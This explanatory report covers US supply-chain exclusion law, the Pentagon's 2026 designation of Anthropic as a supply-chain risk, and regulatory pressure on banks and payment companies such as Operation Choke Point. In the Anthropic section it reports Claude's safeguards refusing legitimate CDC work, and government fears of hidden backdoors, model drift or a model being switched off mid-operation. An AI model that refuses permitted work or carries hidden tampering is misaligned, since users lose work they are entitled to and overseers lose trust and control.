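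### Limits on what an agency can order

Both statutes allow only a short list of actions, and only in a "covered" purchase, which usually means the government has already put a supply-chain requirement into the contract or the competition for it. An agency can reject a bidder that fails a security qualification or scores too low on supply-chain risk. Section 4713 also lets an agency find that a bidder is not "responsible". Under either statute, an agency can refuse to approve a subcontractor, or direct a contractor not to consider a firm for a subcontract "under the contract".

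Neither statute applies to a contractor's unrelated business. Suppose a company builds targeting software for the Army and also sells billing software to hospitals. The Army could order the company to keep a particular AI model out of the targeting software, but it could not use either statute to stop the company from putting the model in its billing software or renting servers to the model's developer. The Pentagon's regulation even excludes equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract.

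The Northern District of California court found nothing in section 3252 that would let the secretary bar a company from other agencies or make all defence contractors drop it. Section 4713 covers more products and agencies, but its subcontracting power doesn't extend to making all defence contractors drop a company either. Hegseth's post therefore went beyond both statutes.

Section 4713 also depends on contract terms that the government has been slow to write. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, the FAR Council has proposed a rule to implement the section. Until the rule is final, an excluded supplier might argue that its contract had no supply-chain clause and that Section 4713 never covered the purchase.

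### Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE

When the government has wanted a wider ban, Congress has passed laws that name the companies. Kaspersky is a Russian maker of antivirus software, which needs deep access to a computer's files. The Department of Homeland Security feared that the Russian state could exploit that access, with or without the company's help. In September 2017 it ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky's products within 30 days and begin removing them within 90, and it let the company respond in writing before making the decision final. That December, Congress banned the software across the federal government. Contractors could no longer supply it to agencies or use it to produce what a contract called for, but they could keep it on unrelated computers. Kaspersky sued, and in 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law as a security measure rather than a punishment.

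Congress reached further into contractors' own operations in section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. The section covers telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and certain radio and video equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. From August 2019, agencies could not buy products or services in which that equipment was a substantial or essential component. From August 2020, they also could not contract with a company that used it in that way, whether or not the use was related to government work. For example, a contractor whose overseas sales office relies on a Huawei router can lose eligibility even if that office never handles a federal contract.

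The law exempts equipment that cannot route or read users' data, and services such as roaming that connect to someone else's network. Contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they use, but they don't have to commission an audit. The ban on use applies to the prime contractor but not to subcontractors. Congress also barred agencies from spending grant and loan money on the equipment and told several of them to prioritise help for organisations that had to replace it, according to the U.S. Code (2022).

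Section 889 is the closest precedent for a ban that extends to a contractor's private business, but it is narrower than Hegseth's post. It restricts which equipment a contractor uses, but a contractor can still sell to Huawei if export controls allow it. Congress gave companies two years to prepare for the ban on use, while Hegseth's order to contractors took effect immediately.

*FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* describes a plan to put section 889 and the multi-agency exclusion orders into one part of the FAR, although contractors would still have to check each regime separately. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the plan is part of a wider rewrite of the FAR that agencies are already applying through class deviations, the method GSA used for its AI clause.

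### The list of Chinese military companies

Since 2021, section 1260H of another defence act has required the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security cannot contract with a listed company, and the Department of Energy cannot give it certain grants, contracts or loans. The June 2026 list added dozens of companies, including AI, robotics and semiconductor firms, according to Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). By August the list had 188 companies, according to 肖's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (2026). China's foreign ministry objects that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

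None of those restrictions forbids private companies from dealing with a listed firm, but listing can still have some of the effect of a secondary boycott. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared listing to a scarlet letter and wrote that Congress created the list partly to warn others away from the companies on it.

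The leading ruling on what the Pentagon must do for a company before listing it concerns Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that help cars measure distance. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued. That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with more grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the unclassified material only after the decision was final.

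In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that this violated Hesai's right to due process. Harm to reputation does not trigger that right by itself, so Hesai also had to show that the government had changed Hesai's legal position. Judge Garcia, writing for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), traced the rule to a 1971 case about a police chief who had posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a particular woman. Hesai met the requirement because it had automatically lost eligibility for certain government contracts and funding, and it did not have to name a contract it had hoped to win.

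The court therefore required the Pentagon to notify a company of a planned listing, give it the unclassified material behind the decision, and let it respond at least in writing before the listing becomes final. Classified evidence can stay secret. The Pentagon can postpone these steps if it shows specifically why early notice would damage national security.

The Pentagon argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese state, for instance by moving assets to new entities. But Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was watching it, and the court was not persuaded that notice of a second listing would have given it any new reason to hide. The argument might be stronger for a secretive company facing its first listing. The Pentagon also called the error harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence it would have submitted. Garcia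 replied that the court could not assume a response would have changed nothing, especially since the Pentagon had added new grounds.

Hesai nonetheless stayed on the list. In earlier cases about foreign terrorist organisations, the D.C. Circuit had found similar violations but left the designations in place while the government corrected its procedure, because of security and foreign policy concerns. It did the same here. The Pentagon had also put Hesai on its June 2026 list, so cancelling the 2024 listing would have achieved little.

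Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a due process claim by DJI, the Chinese drone maker. DJI had argued only that the stigma largely shut it out of its business, and had not pressed the argument about lost contract eligibility that later succeeded for Hesai. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, found that DJI had lost some customers but by its own account still led the market. The court sided with DJI on another point, holding that the lower court was wrong to find support in the unclassified record for the Pentagon's conclusion that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation for that conclusion.

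WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, got more immediate relief by challenging the Pentagon's facts. On 7 August a trial judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing the company's listing while the case continues, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). A listed company may therefore gain more by disproving the government's reasons than by proving that the government skipped a required step.

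The Hesai ruling also bears on section 3252, which, like section 1260H, does not require the government to notify the company. The Northern District of California suggested that Congress left ordinary debarment procedures out of section 3252 because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. But the D.C. Circuit had recognised those rights for a Chinese company and its subsidiary in Hesai nine days earlier, so an American supplier should have at least as strong a claim to notice.

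## The February 2026 orders against Anthropic

The US government gave Anthropic three days' warning and no formal chance to reply before cutting it off. Between 24 February and 5 March 2026, officials issued a private ultimatum, two social media posts, a formal finding under both supply-chain statutes and an internal removal memo. The posts had the broadest scope and the weakest legal basis.

| Date in 2026 | Government act | Legal status |
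|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" | A threat, with no legal effect of its own |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | An order to his own agencies that cites no statute |
| 27 February | Hegseth orders a supply-chain risk designation and bars military contractors from dealing with Anthropic | The designation still needed formal findings; no statute authorised the ban on dealings |
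| 27 February to early March | Civilian agencies block or cancel Claude | Final decisions at eight agencies and interim steps at five, as the California court later found |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation | An exclusion under sections 3252 and 4713, effective at once |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days | An internal instruction that also goes into contractors' contracts |
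| 3 June | Hegseth refuses to reconsider | Leaves the section 4713 exclusion in force |

### A supplier the Pentagon had approved

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA also approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work on government clouds. Anthropic's agreement, worth up to $200 million, followed in July. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of up to the same amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

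Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit wrote that autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nothing in the government's record described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute over these limits became public.

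That dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Hegseth's January memo then extended that demand to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, called the private talks consistently respectful.

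Anthropic and the Pentagon also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum of 24 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

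Hegseth then set the deadline. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. Under this plan, Hegseth would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two limits.

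These threats rest on opposite claims. The label requires a finding that using the company's products endangers national security, while the Act would treat the same products as essential to national security.

Government lawyers later told the court they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a new model before delivery, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. In that case, compelling Anthropic to keep supplying models would have left the military dependent on a company it suspected of tampering. Accepting the ultimatum would not have removed the risk either, as Judge Lin pointed out. This weakens a possible defence of Hegseth, that Claude was essential and only its licence terms were dangerous, so the Pentagon could solve the problem by removing either the terms or the supplier.

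The Pentagon never invoked the Act. In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Two posts in one afternoon

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

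A president can direct agencies within the limits that Congress and the Constitution set. Trump cited no law that allowed a permanent government-wide ban on one company, and he gave Anthropic no way to contest it. Anthropic sued the agencies that carried out his order rather than the president, so it could not easily challenge the post itself.

In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and called the decision "final". He also forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military to do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately.

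Read literally, that last order would have made Google choose between the military and a company it partly owned. Google had its own Pentagon AI award and, according to the ownership disclosure in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), owns at least 10% of Anthropic's stock.

Government lawyers later argued that Hegseth could not have meant the ban literally, because he had no power to issue it. But at a hearing in March they refused to accept a court order blocking it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Hegseth had not withdrawn the ban by late August.

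The legal question was whether the post counted as a final agency action, meaning a decision settled enough, and with enough legal effect, for a court to review. Judge Lin held that the ban did. It came from the head of the department and demanded immediate compliance, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying future contracts to companies that disobeyed. A contractor punished this way might have no written decision to challenge.

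### How civilian agencies responded

Hegseth's authority stops at the Pentagon, so the civilian agencies were following the president. Several moved between Friday 27 February and Monday 2 March:

- GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, the service through which it offers AI tools to other agencies. It announced that it stood with the president against attempts to "politicize" national security work.
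- The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, told staff that it had blocked Claude with immediate effect.
- On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model and wrote that any use was "strictly prohibited".
- On Monday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products "at the direction of" the president.

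The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, went further. It told its teams to pause all agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

None of these agencies had taken part in the contract dispute, and nothing in the record shows that they made their own assessments of Claude's safety. The government described their decisions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional products. Agencies can drop products they no longer want, but these agencies dropped the same product within days of one another and cited the president's post as the reason.

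The California court found that eight agencies, including the Treasury, GSA and the State Department, had made final decisions, while five more, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four of the bodies it had sued, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

### The paperwork

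The Pentagon prepared the formal case for the designation after Hegseth had announced it. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's preliminary background report on Anthropic, dated two days after the ultimatum. Judge Lin found no evidence in that report of the risks the Pentagon later described.

On Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, Michael, who was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memo on the risk. The next day the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it, relying on both supply-chain statutes, sections 3252 and 4713.

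Anthropic received notice on 4 March. It saw the section 4713 determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had filed its lawsuits.

The chief information officer's memo of 5 March implementing the designation gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and from the lists and marketplaces they use to buy technology. (The D.C. Circuit dated the memo 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).) It also applied the ban to all contracts with defence companies and told officials to add it to current and future ones. Unlike Hegseth's post, the memo concerned only work for the Pentagon.

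Accounts differ on what happened to Anthropic's own contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them after the notice. In the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm, partly because no federal agency had yet terminated its contracts. A court order had restored the earlier situation in late March, which may explain part of the difference.

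### The government's reasons

Michael wrote that the danger grew as the talks went on. By his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms that would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. It then asked for an approval role in military operations, used the talks for publicity, and finally questioned how a contractor was using Claude during active operations. He wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become an "unacceptable national security threat".

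The government's main objection was to what Michael called an "operational veto" held by a private company, which, unlike commanders, does not answer to elected officials. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it supplies something a mission depends on but keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. In Thayer's view, the company may criticise the government or decline its business.

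The evidence for an actual approval role is weak. Michael traced the claim to a 4 December meeting where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to relax the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role. Still, having to phone a supplier during an operation would trouble a commander, even if the supplier meant the arrangement as a concession.

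The government also argued that AI models are opaque. Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a court declaration of 17 March, he added that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions. The Pentagon had also started an audit for malicious changes to the Anthropic technology it already used, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

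The narrower worry about new versions is more serious. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but a test may miss a deliberately hidden flaw. The military also can't simply keep the old model, because AI changes so quickly. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit said that everyone knew the Pentagon would need a new model within months (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But the argument applies to any AI developer, and the government accepted in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

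That left trust as the reason specific to Anthropic. Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court he also cited an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The memo could not have influenced the decision, because the press published it on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation.

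The other ground for distrust concerned a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in this sensitive mission, which raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the record identify the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that the company did not object to that use, and the government named no step that Anthropic took to stop it. The record doesn't show whether the executive was questioning Claude's ability, the mission's legality or something else.

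Finally, the government argued that a supplier's limits can make a product fail when users most need it. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making biological or nuclear weapons, and the models do so without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a safeguard blocked legitimate government work, though not on a battlefield, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

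It is weaker evidence about the two limits in dispute, because Anthropic had not built either of them into Claude Gov. When Katsas asked why the company could not train the limit on autonomous warfare into the model, its lawyer Kelly Dunbar replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. Anthropic could enforce the limits only through its contract, and perhaps by withholding the next model.

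### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the consequences of a mistake would be too grave. Amodei told Michael in January that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The claim about reliability concerns current technology, so better models could overturn it, and the Pentagon could test it for itself.

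Anthropic's reason for limiting mass surveillance was mostly legal. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A lawful-use standard offers little protection against uses that lawmakers never considered. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For instance, an analyst might ask a narrow question and get back details about people nobody meant to investigate.

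The government's objection is stronger here than on weapons. A developer may know better than a general how often its model misidentifies a vehicle, but it has no special standing to decide how far surveillance law should reach. Anthropic can reply that it was only declining to license its own product for the surveillance at issue, and that the Pentagon could buy from another company.

Anthropic repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. It wrote in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. It objected to the use of a statute that, in its view, Congress meant to guard against intentional sabotage by hostile actors. At the May hearing, Dunbar suggested that a Pentagon worried about future versions could simply stop buying them.

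Anthropic's offer to help the military stop using Claude weakens the claim that it sought a veto, since its hold would be only temporary. The offer doesn't remove the problem entirely, because Trump and Hegseth both allowed about six months for the change, so the military expected to depend on Claude for a while regardless. Anthropic pointed out that it was awkward for Hegseth to require it to keep serving the Pentagon while forbidding the Pentagon's contractors to use it.

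### Business after the ban

The negotiations continued. Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party on 2 March, but on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He had gone over it with the Pentagon's lawyers and thought the two sides were "very close".

Government lawyers argued that the designation was not punishment for Anthropic's public statements, because the Pentagon kept negotiating after them. That is a fair point about the talks, which Michael conducted, but the threats and the post came from Hegseth. The email also fits poorly with the stated fear that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, since an official who believed this would have little reason to sign a new contract for them.

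In April the government became interested in a new Anthropic model, Mythos. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, the company announced Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The next day the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, this left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, although the California court had already blocked the president's ban.

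On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive". News outlets reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were beginning to deploy it. A tool for finding software flaws may be less risky than a model inside a command system, but the government gave the California court no evidence for that explanation or any other.

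## Pressure on banks, payment firms and app stores

The orders against Anthropic worked through companies that sell to the Pentagon. Officials can also reach a target through companies that don't sell to the government. A shop needs a bank account, a group that collects donations online needs a payment company, and the maker of an iPhone app needs Apple. The bank, the payment company and Apple each need something from the government, even if it is only to be left alone.

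The method suits an official who cannot or will not act against the target directly. Suppose a regulator dislikes a lender that breaks no law. The regulator calls the lender's bank and remarks that customers like this one carry risk. The bank earns little from the lender and could lose a great deal from a bad examination, so it closes the account and sends the lender a letter with no real explanation.

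An official's call to a bank works because the official will still have power over the bank afterwards. It works better if the standard is vague, because the bank can then never show that it has met it. For years US bank supervisors used one such standard, "reputation risk", the danger that public dislike of a bank's customers or activities will hurt the bank. The official can also deny having ordered anything, because the bank made the decision. Officials have sometimes succeeded without one of these advantages.

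### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012 lawyers in the US Justice Department proposed a new way to fight consumer fraud. Many dishonest merchants reach their victims' bank accounts through payment processors, companies that collect money for hundreds or thousands of merchants. The lawyers believed some banks knew about the fraud or ignored the signs. If those banks stopped serving the processors, the merchants could no longer collect. The department named the project Operation Choke Point.

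The US Department of Justice issued 60 subpoenas under Operation Choke Point from February to August 2013, according to *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015), a report by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Office of Inspector General. Twenty went to banks supervised by the FDIC, which insures deposits and oversaw about 4,100 mostly small banks at the end of 2014.

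The Justice Department relied on a 1989 law that lets it seek penalties for fraud "affecting" an insured bank and demand documents without a judge's approval. In an internal memo quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), officials conceded that Congress had not designed the law mainly for consumer fraud, and that the banks under investigation had lost no money. But they argued that serving a fraudulent merchant "affects" a bank by exposing it to risks.

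Officials expected results well before any trial. In their original proposal, they predicted that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of a federal investigation and would quickly re-examine their customers. By September 2013 many of the banks had stopped processing payments for online payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Some states allow these loans and others restrict them, so the banks were unsure whether the lenders were operating legally. The department's lawyers called the result "a significant accomplishment". They recognised that banks might also have dropped legitimate lenders, but decided that this should not change their plans and wrote that it was up to those lenders to convince their banks that they were legitimate.

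Many subpoenas came with a copy of FDIC guidance, including a footnote that named riskier kinds of merchant, such as payday lenders and online sellers of tobacco or firearms. The FDIC had published a longer list in its journal in 2011, with 30 categories that included Ponzi schemes and drug paraphernalia as well as coin dealers, dating services and travel clubs. FDIC officials told the auditors they had not known the guidance was being sent with the subpoenas. Justice Department staff said they had enclosed it to help banks find the right documents, but bankers could easily have read it as a warning about serving those merchants.

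FDIC staff said that the list reflected what the payments industry already considered risky. The auditors found support for this in the policies of six companies, including Visa, PayPal and Google. Of the 30 categories on the list, 28 were flagged or banned by at least one of the six.

Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee believed that the FDIC wanted the list to change banks' behaviour. *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), their report, said that FDIC policymakers had discussed how to make sure bankers would see the list and "get the message". According to American Banker, the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, later told the House that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships, and he called this a "failure" by the agency.

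### One bank in the Midwest

The clearest evidence of how this pressure works comes from a bank that the FDIC's Chicago office supervised. Auditors from the inspector general's office used emails and interviews to reconstruct what happened there. In October 2012, before the Justice Department had sent any subpoenas, an examiner noticed that an unusual number of the bank's electronic debits were coming back unpaid. Nearly all of the returned debits came from one payday lender.

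The Chicago regional director told headquarters about the lender in November and, in the same email, withdrew a recommendation for a seat on an FDIC advisory committee. Examiners visited in December, found that the bank had reasonable fraud controls, and suggested some improvements.

In February 2013 an FDIC field supervisor told a bank's executives that the main concern about a lender the bank served was reputation, because the lender had an F rating from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that grades companies. Right after the call, the supervisor wrote to a colleague that the rating was the best argument available, since the bank was legally entitled to keep the customer and was managing the relationship reasonably. A week later the FDIC's regional office wrote to the bank's board that it generally found activities related to payday lending "unacceptable for an insured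 depository institution".

The bank hired a consultant, who found no significant risk, and state regulators did not object to the relationship. In June the bank gave up the payment business anyway and complained to the FDIC about its treatment. The field supervisor reported to Chicago that "moral persuasion" had succeeded, adding that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any."

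Nobody at headquarters had given the regional director a written order. The director told the auditors that senior management, including the chairmen, seemed to disapprove of such business, and said a former senior official had told regional directors to have banks submit plans for leaving it. That official denied saying so. Of the five other regional directors, two also felt that headquarters expected them to discourage the business, and three thought it was acceptable if the bank followed the rules.

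The FDIC's written policy let banks serve payday lenders. In a 2011 email, an associate director wrote that "because of legal considerations" the FDIC had never publicly stated otherwise, but that its public posture made its view clear. The associate director had not consulted a lawyer. Still, the email is a good description of deniability, since a bank could work out what its supervisor wanted while the FDIC could point to a policy that allowed the opposite.

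### What the documents proved

The documents prove that Justice Department lawyers knew their subpoenas might lead banks to drop lawful lenders, and continued anyway. They also prove that FDIC officials pushed at least one bank to end a lawful relationship without a sound legal basis. They don't prove that the FDIC ran Operation Choke Point. Two FDIC staff lawyers together spent about 50 hours on the operation, and the inspector general considered the agency's part "inconsequential". The audit found no evidence that the FDIC had used its list to target banks.

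The auditors reviewed 23 banks and found pressure only over payday lenders, not a campaign against gun shops or tobacco sellers. Executives at 18 banks knew of the 2011 article, and those at 14 of them did not think it discouraged banks from serving the merchants on the list.

The auditors chose the 23 banks by judgement, so that finding can't be generalized to all the banks the FDIC supervises. The FDIC also kept no central record of its letters to banks about payment processing. According to the House committee, BankUnited dropped the online business of a Miami gun dealer in 2014. The audit would not have covered BankUnited because it was a national bank, supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

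A trade group gave Congress several letters that banks had sent when closing accounts. Bank of America cited "current regulatory trends", and Hancock Bank blamed the "heightened scrutiny required by our regulators". The letters are good evidence of what banks told their customers but weaker evidence of what regulators told the banks, because a bank that wants to drop an unprofitable customer may find it convenient to blame the government.

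The investigations also targeted suspected fraud. By July 2015 the Justice Department had sued three financial institutions. The department's internal ethics office concluded that facts pointing to mass-market fraud supported the few subpoenas about online payday lending, according to American Banker. The office also found that some department memos "seemed to disparage" payday lending and called the industry's concern understandable.

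The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014. From January 2015 it required staff to put in writing any recommendation to close a deposit account and to get the regional director's approval. It also banned recommendations based only on reputation risk. The Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that Operation Choke Point was over and would not return (*Justice Department Formally Ends 'Operation Choke Point'*, ABA Banking Journal, 2017).

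Payday lenders sued the regulators in 2014 and settled with the FDIC in May 2019. In a letter published with the FDIC's *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, the agency acknowledged that "certain employees" had acted inconsistently with its policies on payday lenders and had created "misperceptions" about them. It promised more training for examiners, and the lenders dropped the case. The OCC (2019) denied taking part in Operation Choke Point and said it had made no concessions (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2019). The lawsuit ended without a judgment on whether the pressure had been illegal.

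Under the 2015 policy, regional directors had reported no recommendations to close accounts by the time of the settlement. Either examiners had stopped pressing banks to close accounts, or they were still doing so in ways that did not count as recommendations.

### WikiLeaks loses its payment companies

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began releasing classified US diplomatic cables. Within about ten days Amazon had stopped hosting the organization's website, and PayPal, MasterCard, Visa and the Swiss bank PostFinance had stopped handling its money.

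When PayPal cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, it at first cited only its own ban on using the service to encourage or facilitate illegal activity, in a blog post quoted by The Next Web. A few days later a PayPal vice-president, Osama Bedier, told a conference in Paris, "State Dept told us these were illegal activities", according to The Hindu. The State Department's spokesman, Philip Crowley, replied that the government "did not write to PayPal requesting any action", as quoted in RNZ's *PayPal says it cut WikiLeaks on US advice* (2010).

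Both men may have been right, because the letter Bedier refers to in MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010) was sent by the State Department to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal. The accusation against WikiLeaks was enough for PayPal to act under its own terms, although no court had ruled that publishing the cables was a crime.

Members of Congress were more direct. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about its dealings with WikiLeaks shortly before Amazon dropped the site. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason and cited its terms of service. *Documents Show Lieberman, King Behind Financial Blockade of WikiLeaks* (Tennant, 2012), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, alleged that Lieberman and Representative Peter King had also pressured MasterCard. It relied on European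 Commission documents that WikiLeaks itself had released, so the allegation deserves more caution than the PayPal exchange.

The State Department doesn't supervise PayPal, and a senator cannot fine Amazon, so these officials had much less power over the companies than a bank examiner has over a bank. The companies still stopped serving WikiLeaks within days. WikiLeaks was a small and controversial customer, and few other companies could replace the ones it lost. Tennant reports that Visa and MasterCard handled 97% of card transactions in the European Union, and that WikiLeaks claimed to have lost 95% of its revenue.

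### The letters asking banks to pause crypto business

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC wrote to several banks asking them to pause work on products involving cryptocurrency. In a March 2022 letter quoted in Blockworks' *Coinbase's fray with the FDIC continues*, the FDIC told one bank that it had not yet worked out which regulatory filings, if any, a new financial product would need. "As a result," it wrote, "we respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity."

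The public first learned of the letters from the FDIC's inspector general, who mentioned them in an October 2023 review. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, then had the research firm History Associates request copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC refused, and History Associates sued in June 2024. The FDIC released heavily blacked-out versions that December and a fuller set, with two more letters, on 3 January 2025. It still hid the names of banks, products and blockchains, according to Banking Dive.

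Keely (2025) reported for Law360, in *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity*, that the FDIC asked banks to hold back their own crypto products but did not question ordinary services for crypto companies. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, saw in the letters "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity" and said they confirmed "Operation Chokepoint 2.0", the industry's name for an alleged campaign to cut crypto companies off from banks. The letters do not confirm such a campaign.

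The requests also have a reasonable explanation. The FDIC would have had to repay depositors if a new crypto business had brought down a bank, and several large crypto companies collapsed in 2022. A supervisor may well want to understand a product before it goes on sale. These officials also put their requests in writing, which the Chicago office had done only in part.

In the 2023 review, the inspector general criticised the FDIC for asking banks to pause without setting a timetable for its answers or telling them how they would know that a review was over. One of the letters published by the FDIC (2025), dated October 2022, deals with a partnership that the bank had presented to FDIC staff 17 months earlier. Unlike a formal refusal, a request to wait gave the bank no decision to challenge, and few bankers would sue a supervisor over one product. In March 2025, under new leadership, the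 FDIC told banks that they no longer needed its prior approval for crypto activities that the law permits.

### The 2025 order on fair banking

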